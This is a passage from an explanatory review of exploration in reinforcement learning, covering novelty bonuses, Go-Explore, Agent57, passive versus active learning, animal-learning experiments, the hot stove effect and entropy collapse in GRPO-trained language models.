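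After 50 million frames, the agent with this bonus consistently got through 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had seen very little of the level. By 100 million frames, one run regularly scored 6,600. Bellemare and colleagues had also changed the learning rule, which improved results with and without the bonus, so the bonus does not explain the whole gain over earlier agents. They then added the bonus to a second learning algorithm and trained it on 60 games. It failed to beat random play by at least 50% on 10 games, down from 15 without the bonus.

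A follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), asked whether a better density model would lead to better exploration.

### Prediction errors and the noisy television

Another way to measure novelty is to have the agent predict what will happen next and give it a bonus when it is wrong. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tried this on 14 Atari games. Agents with the bonus learned much faster than agents using epsilon-greedy, but they scored lower on Q*bert. The predictor could not keep up with a dramatic change in that game, so almost every state earned about the same bonus.

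Prediction errors can also mislead an agent even when the predictor is as good as it can be. Suppose an agent watches coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25 however many tosses it sees. An agent that receives this error as a bonus could keep tossing the coin for the rest of its training. Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent keeps watching a screen of static.

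Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. They used "sticky actions", a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. When the agent stood at the boundary between two rooms, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so it kept moving back and forth, collecting a bonus that never ran out. It averaged 400 points, the value of the first key and one door. An agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but no bonus averaged 2,497.

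One remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error after each new experience. The agent then gets no reward from the coin, because the error stays at 0.25. But measuring learning progress takes a lot of computation for large networks.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead tries to ignore whatever the agent cannot influence. It converts each screen s into a shorter list of features φ(s), and it trains those features by using them to work out which action the agent took between two screens. Static on a television is no help with that task, so the features tend to leave it out. The bonus is the error in predicting the next screen's features:

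‖ predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′) ‖²

This remedy can fail if the agent can press a button that changes the channel, because the picture then reveals which action the agent took and the features may include the television again.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues changed what the agent has to predict. In random network distillation (RND), one network, the target, starts with random parameters and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of numbers, f(s). A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers from the screens the agent has seen, and the bonus is its error:

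‖ predictor(s) − f(s) ‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but the method works because a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar screen. The coin no longer causes trouble, because heads and tails each have a fixed target and the predictor can learn both. Static never repeats exactly, so it can keep producing a bonus until the predictor has learned to match the target on static in general.

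With RND, PPO averaged 8,152 points after about 2 billion frames. This combination was the first method to beat the average human on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Even agents that never received the game's score found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21, because keys and doors lead to new places whether or not they earn points.

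The bonus was less effective at encouraging long-term plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors, which means passing up immediate points elsewhere. RND agents rarely did this. Once they had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often began jumping back and forth over a skull or moving in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience.

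RND was still in use in 2024, when *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* combined it with PPO for experiments on this game.

### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier methods had two weaknesses. The first is detachment, in which an agent loses track of promising places. For example, it may use up the bonus in the first part of a corridor, wander off, and have no incentive to return and explore the rest. The second is derailment, in which exploratory actions stop the agent from getting back to a place it could explore from. Suppose the way back takes 500 steps, the agent acts at random on 1% of them, and half of those random actions are fatal. The agent will get back only about 8% of the time.

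Their method, Go-Explore, has no novelty bonus. It keeps an archive of places the agent has reached, grouping screens that look alike into "cells" by shrinking them to small, coarse grey images. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those with few visits. A cell that C earlier rounds of exploration have visited has a weight of 1/√(C + 1).
2. Return to it by loading a saved state of the simulator.
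3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the agent keeps going in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with the actions that led there. If the agent has found a better route to an old cell, replace the old route.

The result is a list of actions that may fail if anything in the game changes slightly. A second phase therefore uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy with sticky actions switched on.

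The final policies averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier result under the same rules. Ecoffet and colleagues then gave the algorithm knowledge of the game by using level, room, position and keys held to define cells. The average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. An earlier version of the method, *Go-Explore* (2019), had averaged 666,474 with the same kind of knowledge.

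Loading saved states is a large advantage, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that has to return to each cell by playing the game. When given knowledge of the game, this version averaged 97,728 points. That is far below 1.7 million but well above the scores of earlier methods, which suggests that returning before exploring helps even without saved states.

A simulated robot task gave a cleaner comparison between Go-Explore and PPO. A robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and received a reward only if it succeeded. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count bonus found none in 2 billion, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found a way to reach every shelf within 20 million frames, and 198 of the 200 policies trained from its routes were reliable.

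### Agent57: a range of policies

How much an agent should explore depends on the game and on how far it has got. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, trained 32 policies together, from highly exploratory to purely exploitative. Policy j learns from

game reward + βⱼ × bonus

and has its own discount factor. Exploitative policies have a β near zero and look far ahead, while exploratory ones have a larger β and a shorter horizon. The bonus comes from an earlier agent called Never Give Up and has two parts:

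bonus = novelty within this episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first part compares the current screen with a memory of the episode so far, so returning to the same place soon stops producing a bonus. The second part, α, measures long-term novelty using RND and can multiply the bonus by up to five.

At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses one of the 32 policies based only on their game scores in recent episodes, because the best policy can change during training. On some games, it chose exploratory policies at first and more exploitative ones later.

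A simple test shows why an agent needs to estimate the value of the two kinds of reward separately. An agent in an empty 15 × 15 room receives a reward for picking up a coin, which ends the episode. If the novelty bonus is large enough, the best plan is to avoid the coin and visit every other square. Never Give Up used one network to estimate the combined value of both rewards for every policy, and even the policy that was supposed to ignore the bonus had trouble collecting the coin as the bonus grew. Agent57 used a separate network for each kind of reward, which made it much less sensitive to the size of the bonus.

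Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but the last, Skiing, took 78 billion. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) built on Agent57 to create MEME, which passed the benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames. To make learning more efficient, MEME trained each policy on the experience of all of them and let new information spread faster through its value estimates.

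The table gives average scores on Montezuma's Revenge except where it says otherwise.

| Year | Method | Score | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN with epsilon-greedy | 0 | 200 million |
| 2016 | Pseudo-counts | 6,600 (best run) | 100 million |
| 2018 | RND | 8,152 | 2 billion |
| 2020 | Agent57 | 8,666 | 90 billion |
| 2020 | Go-Explore | 43,791 | 2 billion per exploring run, then 10 billion |
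| 2020 | Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 1 billion per exploring run, then 10 billion |
| 2022 | MEME | 12,437 | 1 billion |

The test conditions also differed. RND and Go-Explore were tested with sticky actions, while the figures for Agent57 and MEME come from an easier version without them. With sticky actions, MEME averaged 9,429.

### Testing the bonuses on every game

Such scores depend on the bonus, the learning algorithm and the amount of training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the effect of the bonus. They used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and changed only how it explored. They compared epsilon-greedy with RND, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and two kinds of pseudo-count, one with a simple density model and one with a neural network. They also tested Noisy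 Networks, which adds random noise to the agent's parameters and uses no bonus. The agents trained for 200 million frames on each of 60 games, with sticky actions.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, well above the agents without a bonus. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module scored only slightly higher than those agents. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts, and pseudo-counts from the neural density model did no better than those from the simple one. At 200 million frames, each method did better than in its original paper, so some of the field's apparent progress in exploration probably came from better learning algorithms.

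The bonuses had no advantage on the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore because rewards were rare. Epsilon-greedy did clearly better on Gravitar and equally well on the other five. Rainbow could learn these games with epsilon-greedy, although they had seemed hard because DQN failed on them with the same method.

Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by about as much on others. Only Noisy Networks improved scores generally, although it did worse than most bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. Scores from partway through training, after 50 million frames, show how uneven the effects were:

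| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Simple pseudo-counts | RND | Noisy Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 904 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 4,433 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 4,959 | 6,489 | 13,982 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 62 | 64 |

Tuning was not the only reason the bonuses did poorly outside Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers usually chose a bonus's strength on that game, which might cause too much exploration elsewhere, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and the simple pseudo-counts on five other games. Scores rose on those five, but the bonuses still brought little benefit across the rest of the suite. The choice of test game may have mattered more. If researchers keep only the bonuses that open the most rooms in one game, they will end up with methods that suit that game.

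The researchers also extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and a few easier ones. Only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge. Scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell, perhaps because the bonuses had run out while the agents were still stuck.

These results come from adding bonuses to one strong agent, without other parts of the original systems, such as RND's separate value estimates for points and novelty. Agent57 also shows that an agent can do well on both kinds of game if it can turn its bonus down. But the bonus seems to matter for only a few games. An earlier agent with no novelty bonus beat the human benchmark on 54 of the 57 games when Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave it a bandit that adjusted only how far ahead the agent looked.

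### Exploring without a novelty bonus

Researchers have since adapted novelty bonuses to language models, but some of the more striking recent results in simulators come from agents without them. In contrastive reinforcement learning, an agent receives a goal, such as an image of a block in the right place, instead of a reward. A network learns to score how likely a goal state is to follow from a given state and action. It trains on the agent's own attempts, learning to distinguish states that came later in the same attempt from states taken from other attempts. The policy then chooses actions with a high score for the goal.

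Grace Liu, Michael Tang and Benjamin Eysenbach gave such an agent a single difficult goal in *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024). Although it started with no experience anywhere near the goal, a simulated robot arm learned to move its gripper, then to push a block, and then to pick it up and place it, all before it had reached the goal once. It explored less once it could reach the goal reliably.

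The three researchers had no clear theoretical explanation. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) proposes that the learned scores act as an implicit reward, which encourages exploration before the agent has reached the goal and exploitation afterwards. If so, the agent still has an incentive to explore, but nobody designed it as a bonus. The method also works only if someone can show the agent what success looks like.

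Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (2025), learns to predict how its environment will respond to its actions and uses predicted sequences of events to improve its policy. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations or a planned series of easier tasks. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground. Dreamer explored by sampling actions from its policy, with an entropy term to keep them varied.

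The designers had made exploration easier in two ways. They rewarded the agent for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. They also made blocks break faster, because an agent that samples its actions rarely holds a button down long enough to break one at normal speed. Dreamer's success therefore shows how much a world model can do with intermediate rewards. It is weaker evidence about tasks like the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must take many correct actions before it receives any reward.

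A successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), obtained diamonds after learning only from recordings of human players, who had already done the exploring.

### What a simulator makes easy

All of these agents could fail as often as they needed to. Go-Explore's first phase also loads saved states, which no physical robot can do. In its shelf task, the arm sometimes pushed the object out of reach. The comparison agents started again in the simulator after 300 steps, whereas in a real workshop someone would have to fetch the object.

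The way Burda and colleagues calculated the novelty bonus also gave agents less reason to avoid dying. They let the agent count bonuses from after the current game ended, reasoning that a curious player would risk losing to reach a secret room. Agents explored more rooms this way, but the method relies on there being another game. Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can lead agents to repeat unsafe actions in real settings such as robotics. A novelty bonus could make this worse, because dangerous situations will be novel to an agent that has rarely been in them. The agent may then seek them out, as the RND agents did with skulls and lasers.

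Designers of game experiments also know a lot about where the rewards are. Ecoffet and colleagues included keys and room numbers in their cells because they knew progress depended on them, and this raised Go-Explore's average score about fortyfold. Researchers can choose the strength of a bonus by checking which value gives the best final score. They can also tell that an agent that has found 22 rooms has missed two, because they know the level has 24, but nobody would know the number of rooms in an unfamiliar environment.

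## Experiments that separate choosing experience from learning from it

When a novelty bonus raises an agent's score, the improvement could come from the different experience the agent learned from, from the agent's control over that experience, which let it act on its latest estimates and see what happened, or from both. To separate these effects, researchers can give two learners the same experience and let only one of them control it.

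### Two kittens on a carousel

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein separated choosing experience from learning from it in a 1963 experiment with kittens. As Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) recount in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, the kittens grew up in the dark and spent three hours a day in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk around, and a mechanical linkage moved the other along with it, so both saw much the same scenes. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens could tell the two sides apart, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so.

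A follow-up experiment by Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether the passive kittens had failed simply because weeks of being carried had made them reluctant to move. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second, whereas a general reluctance to move should have made them fail with both.

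Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result, and one team suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention. The team gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to judge depth, although neither walked. Passive kittens that got the same amount of light but had nothing to hold their attention did not learn to. Walking therefore seems to help kittens learn to judge depth, probably by keeping them attentive, but it isn't necessary.

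Held's experiments on adults had a similar history. People wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Several later studies found that people could adapt during passive movement, and some found that they could adapt without moving at all. By the 1970s, most researchers in the field thought that self-produced movement helped but wasn't essential.

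The passive kitten in the carousel also had less information than the active one, because it saw the scene change but had no record of the steps that changed it. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (2020) raises the possibility that both kittens saw equally well and that the passive one had only failed to connect what it saw with how to move. With computer agents, researchers can give the passive learner a full record of the actions as well.

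### Two agents in tandem

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) modelled their experiment on the carousel. They paired two copies of Double DQN, a version of DQN designed to overrate actions less. The active agent played an Atari game and stored its most recent million steps. Both agents trained on identical batches from that store, in the same order. Each batch contained screens, actions, rewards and the screens that followed. The two networks differed only in their random starting parameters. The passive agent played only in tests and did not learn from them.

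Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that the active agent learned from. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the active agent's data, on average. Disagreement does little harm where the choice of action hardly matters, as is often true in Pong, but in most games it led to much worse play. In about 12 games, the passive agent also increasingly overrated some actions as training went on.

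Small errors can have this effect because the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose a state has one good action, which makes up most of the data, and five worse ones that the active agent rarely tried. If the passive agent has a 20% chance of overrating each of the five enough to prefer it, there is a 67% chance that it prefers at least one of them. The active agent makes such errors too but corrects them by acting on them, which the passive agent can't do. The passive agent's mistakes also take it to states that the active agent rarely visited, where its own estimates are even worse.

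This makes the experiment less direct evidence about exploration than it may seem. The passive agent learned from all of its partner's random actions, but it couldn't exploit, meaning try the actions that it rated highest itself. As Ostrovski and colleagues note, exploitation corrects estimates that are too high, while exploration corrects estimates that are too low. The greedy agent that gave up on the better slot machine after one unlucky try had the opposite problem, because its estimate was too low and it didn't explore to correct it.

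### A competent agent that gets worse

A second version of the experiment, the "forked tandem", also removed the difference in starting parameters. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent until it played well, copied it, and stopped the original from learning. The original kept playing, and the copy learned from its games. Although the copy started with the same policy as the agent producing its data, its play still deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. It deteriorated more slowly when the copy trained on a fixed store of the original's last million steps. That store came from many slightly different policies, so it probably covered more of the alternatives.

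Ostrovski and colleagues used these set-ups to separate three possible causes. One was bootstrapping, in which Q-learning updates estimates using other estimates, so errors can spread. To test this, they replaced the passive agent's learning targets with targets calculated from the active agent's network, so that both agents trained on the same data towards the same targets. The passive agent stopped overrating actions relative to the active agent, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

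They also trained the forked copy to predict the returns in its data without bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate for that data, but an agent that used them to choose actions did badly, because the network was wrong about actions that rarely appeared in the data. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it.

Gaps in the data mattered much more. When the active agent took random actions more often, the passive agent's score rose relative to its partner's. This could be partly because the partner played worse, since frequent random actions interfere with precise control. The forked version is a cleaner test because the original has already finished learning, and more frequent random actions helped the copy keep its skill there too. Sticky actions, which add randomness to the game itself, made no substantial difference, as one would expect, since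 they don't lead the agent to choose actions it would otherwise neglect.

The third possible cause was the neural network, which has to estimate the values of actions that rarely appear in its training data. The gap between the agents shrank as the passive agent used more layers of its partner's network, and when it trained only the last layer itself, it played about as well as its partner. Training it more on the same data made it play worse, so too little training alone did not explain the gap. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure to narrow data combined with a flexible network that generalises wrongly beyond them.

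When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. The researchers conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless something else restrains it. They ran most of the detailed tests on only four games. Those tests show that, for this kind of agent, learning from another agent's experience is not equivalent to gathering its own. But the passive agent also did better when its partner took more random actions, so the tests don't show that an agent must explore for itself.

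### When passive learning works

Two years earlier, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN agents on 60 Atari games and saved everything the agents did, about 50 million steps per agent. They then trained new agents on these records alone and scored them on a scale where random play is 0% and the fully trained DQN is 100%.

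A new DQN agent with the original settings had a median score of 83% and beat the fully trained DQN on only 17 of the 60 games. Switching to Adam, a different method for adjusting the network, raised the median to 112% and the number of wins to 41. The best method, REM, trains on random mixtures of many value estimates. It won on 49 games, and its median of 124% was slightly above the 119% that C51, a stronger agent than DQN, had achieved by playing the games itself.

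The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Agarwal and colleagues' plain DQN agent also did worse offline than online on most games. Their successful agents used better learning methods than the agent that collected the data and, in these final comparisons, trained for five times as many updates. Ostrovski and colleagues also tried the Adam optimizer, but they gave it to both agents. Both improved, and the gap between them remained.

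The agents also learned from different data. The tandem agent trained at any moment on a million recent steps, while Agarwal and colleagues' agents could use data from the whole of DQN's training, from poor early play to the final policy. When Agarwal and colleagues kept a random tenth of the recorded episodes on five games, REM still roughly matched the fully trained DQN on most of them, but performance collapsed with a random hundredth. When the offline agents were given only data from the first tenth of training, when the DQN agents were still fairly poor, they beat the best policy in the data on most games.

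Agarwal and colleagues also tested their agents repeatedly in the real game during training and reported the best result. The agents got worse if they trained for too long, and someone with only recorded data could not use such tests to decide when to stop.

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how much the right training data depend on the learning method. The table gives scores from a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, where higher is better. The first method copies the recorded actions, and BCQ is a form of Q-learning that stays close to them.

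| Source of the data | Copying | DQN | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Expert play | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Expert play with noise | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| A whole training run | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

DQN learned less from expert data than from random play. Expert data contain almost no mistakes, so DQN can't learn from them which actions are mistakes. Copying the expert avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimating the value of actions the expert didn't take, but copying does worse when the data are noisy. BCQ does well on every source except random play, which suggests that an agent can compensate for narrow data by staying close to the actions in the data.

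### Collecting data for its breadth

If breadth is what matters, data from an agent that ignores rewards should also work. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener et al., 2022) tested this with a method called ExORL. An agent first explores by controlling a simulated body for a million steps without any task reward, usually guided by a novelty measure such as RND. The researchers then label each recorded step with the reward it would have earned on some task. A second agent learns the task from this record alone.

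The second agent was usually TD3, a standard algorithm with no special protection against gaps in the data. With exploratory data, it generally beat algorithms designed for offline learning. Across four tasks with a simulated walker, TD3 scored on average 106% higher with exploratory data than with data from an agent that had been learning to stand. Much of the advantage came from tasks such as walking and running, which that agent had not been trained to do. On those tasks, a mixture with 25% exploratory data worked nearly as well as purely exploratory data.

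ExORL varies how the first agent explores, and the second agent never interacts with the environment during training. It shows that an agent can learn well without exploring for itself if another has explored broadly enough. The method has limits even in simulators. TD3 remained well short of the best possible policy on a running task with a simulated cheetah, where the exploring agent probably saw too little fast running. With a robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the novelty measures, because those measures pushed the arm into useless positions outside its workspace. The researchers also knew the reward function for every task, which let them label the records afterwards.

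Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined the two lines of work in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They used DreamerV3, the agent that collected diamonds in Minecraft, on 31 simulated tasks. An active agent collected its own data, a tandem agent trained on the same batches in the same order, and a third agent had all the data from the start. The two agents that did not collect data generally did worse than the active agent. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median place on its final route appeared 650 times in the data it had collected, compared with 37 times for the tandem agent's route and about 55 for the third agent's.

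DreamerV3 practises inside its own learned model of the world, so its policy can learn to exploit errors in the model. An active agent corrects such an error after acting on it and failing, but a passive agent never tests it and keeps practising on the faulty model. Giving the tandem agent an exact copy of its partner's model at every training step almost closed the performance gap between them on some tasks, but the gap remained large on others.

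Both remedies from the earlier studies worked here. Data from a purely exploratory agent helped the offline agents, but it was much worse than data from an agent pursuing the task on two hard tasks (making a four-legged robot run and having an arm pick up and place an object). Combining the task reward with an exploration bonus worked better for the running robot. The third agent did worse when it learned from only the second half of the active agent's training, which served as expert data, than when it learned from the full record.

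The other remedy was to let the offline agent act occasionally. Adding 10% self-collected data restored its performance to about the active agent's level. An adaptive version collected data only when the model's errors on new attempts were more than 1.35 times its errors on the recorded data, and it needed less than 6% self-collected data on average. That figure excludes the test attempts used to measure the errors, which also require access to the environment. On a real robot, these tests would carry the same risks as any other attempt.

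In all of these studies, the data must include the alternatives that the learner might wrongly prefer, or the learner must either avoid those alternatives or be able to try them. This is the practical counterpart of the coverage condition in the proofs. Enough exploration is necessary, but the learner doesn't have to do it itself.

### Songbirds with their variability turned down

A young zebra finch learns its song from an adult tutor over two or three months. At first its attempts vary widely, but over thousands of repetitions they settle into a stable copy. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) traced much of this variation to a brain region called LMAN, which sends signals to the pathway that controls singing. When they silenced LMAN with a drug, the young birds' songs quickly became much more regular, and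 the variation returned when the drug wore off.

Experiments on learning often use adult birds, whose songs still vary slightly in pitch. A computer plays a burst of unpleasant noise whenever the bird sings one syllable below a chosen pitch, and over several days the bird raises that syllable's pitch to avoid the noise. The bird needs some variation in pitch to learn this, because it has to compare the results of different pitches.

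*Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* (2022) used skin stimulation instead of noise. Birds learned to change their pitch before researchers destroyed LMAN, but six birds tested afterwards no longer learned. Five birds that had a sham operation still did. This kind of learning therefore needs LMAN, but the operation removes everything LMAN does, so the experiment can't show that the missing variation was the reason.

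Charlesworth, Warren and Brainard (2012) separated choosing experience from learning from it in *Covert skill learning in a cortical-basal ganglia circuit*. They left the circuit that includes LMAN working but blocked its output to the song pathway while they trained Bengalese finches to change their songs. The birds showed no improvement during training, but as soon as the researchers removed the block, the birds sang the improved version without further practice. When the researchers silenced LMAN itself during training, the birds did not learn.

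The circuit had therefore learned from variation it did not produce. Other parts of the brain still made the song vary a little, and the circuit could apparently register which variants had better results. Because some variation remained, the experiment doesn't show that birds can learn without variation.

The sudden improvement makes sense if LMAN also carries the learned correction. *Dynamic top-down biasing implements rapid adaptive changes to individual movements* (2023) supports this by showing that brief electrical disruption of LMAN just before the trained syllable removed the learned change in pitch. So a bird with its LMAN output blocked may have learned the correction but been unable to use it. LMAN isn't needed for every change in song, though. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023) reports that adult finches could recover their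 songs without LMAN after damage to another song region.

Zai, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning* that birds learn from only part of the variation in their pitch. All 18 of their birds moved their pitch away from the noise over several days, but half of them triggered it more often in the evening than in the morning, because their pitch also drifted over the day. A model in which birds learned from one random component of the variation and ignored the rest fit the pitch records better than a standard model, with an average error of 5.8 Hz instead of 9.1 Hz.

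That is hard to reconcile with a circuit that learns from variation produced elsewhere. The 2012 experiment is the stronger evidence on this point because Charlesworth and colleagues intervened directly. Zai and colleagues inferred the sources of variation from behaviour, and a version of their model that learned from all of the variation fitted only slightly worse. Their broader claim, that some variation is useless for learning, is supported by earlier work in which random disturbances imposed on people's movements did not help them succeed.

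Practice also matters when a bird returns to a song it already knows. In *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird* (2024), researchers trained finches to change their pitch and then muted them. When one bird got its voice back, its pitch had returned only about 27% of the way to the original, even though the bird had regained its voice three times in between.

### The hot stove effect

People can also learn too little about an option because they avoid it after a bad result. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. If the bad result was only bad luck, the person is left with a false belief and no way to correct it, which researchers call a learning trap.

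*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) uses a standard reinforcement learning model to show when people are most likely to get stuck avoiding a risky option that pays more on average. Suppose a safe option always pays 10, a risky one pays 30 or nothing with equal probability, and a learner starts with the correct estimate of 15 for the risky option. If the learning rate α is 0.5, a single payoff of nothing cuts that estimate to 7.5, and a learner that always takes the option it rates higher never tries the risky one again. If α is 0.1, the estimate falls below 10 only after four such payoffs in a row.

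In the model, the trap is worst when α is large, when the learner rarely takes the option it rates lower, or both. A learner that occasionally samples the risky option can recover, as the epsilon-greedy learner did with the slot machines.

An experiment can test this by telling people what the option they rejected would have paid, so that they get the information without having to explore. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022) did this in a task where the value of one option gradually rose for some participants and fell for others. The table shows how often they picked the better option in the second part of the task.

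| Feedback | Option improves | Option gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen option only | 44% | 67% |
| Both options | 52% | 64% |

When people saw feedback only on the option they chose, they were 23 percentage points worse at adapting to an improvement than to a decline. That fits the hot stove effect, because people who had stopped choosing an option could not see it improve. Showing people the results of both options cut the gap to 12 points, so roughly half of it disappeared once they no longer had to explore to get the information. The rest must have another cause, since these participants could see the improvement and were still slow to respond to it.

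Following other people's choices can also lead someone out of the trap. In the social version of the model, and in experiments with groups of people, a minority who still chose the risky option could draw others back to it, giving them a chance to discover that it paid better.

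## Experiments with language models trained by reinforcement

Training can cause something like the hot stove effect in a language model. As rewarded answers become more likely, the model samples other approaches less often, so it has fewer chances to learn whether they work.

Most experiments on exploration in language models use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs tests on the model's code. The models in public studies usually have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (0.5B to 32B), which is small by current standards.

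### Learning from a group of answers

The most widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of complete answers, usually 8 or 16.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
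3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage:

   A = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

4. It makes every token in an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer has −0.26, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a mistaken step in a successful solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

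The algorithm usually makes several updates from the same batch of answers, and a rule called clipping limits how far they can move the policy. Once a token in a successful answer has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling, the algorithm stops reinforcing it. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60% in one round, but a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A common variant, "clip-higher", raises the limit to 28% so that rare tokens can rise further.

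If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

The model learns nothing from the other 98.4% of groups, so it needs on average about 63 groups, or 1,000 answers, to get one it can learn from. It also learns nothing from groups in which every answer is right. Training therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

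### Entropy collapse

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this kind of training reduces the variety of a model's outputs. They trained 11 base models, which had previously been trained only to predict text, on maths and coding problems. The models came from four families and had 0.5B to 32B parameters. In every run, policy entropy fell sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, while test scores rose quickly and levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score. After 800 steps, both figures were above 90%.

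A simple formula fitted the relationship between the two:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is the test score, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants for a given model and set of training problems. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.6, the score would be 27% at an entropy of 0.5, 38% at 0.1, and 40% at 0. The last figure, b − a, is the ceiling, which the model reaches when its outputs have no variety left. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms also gave the same curve on a 7B model.

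The fall in entropy follows from what training reinforces. To a first approximation, the change in entropy after an update with learning rate η is

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov( log π(a | s), A(s, a) )

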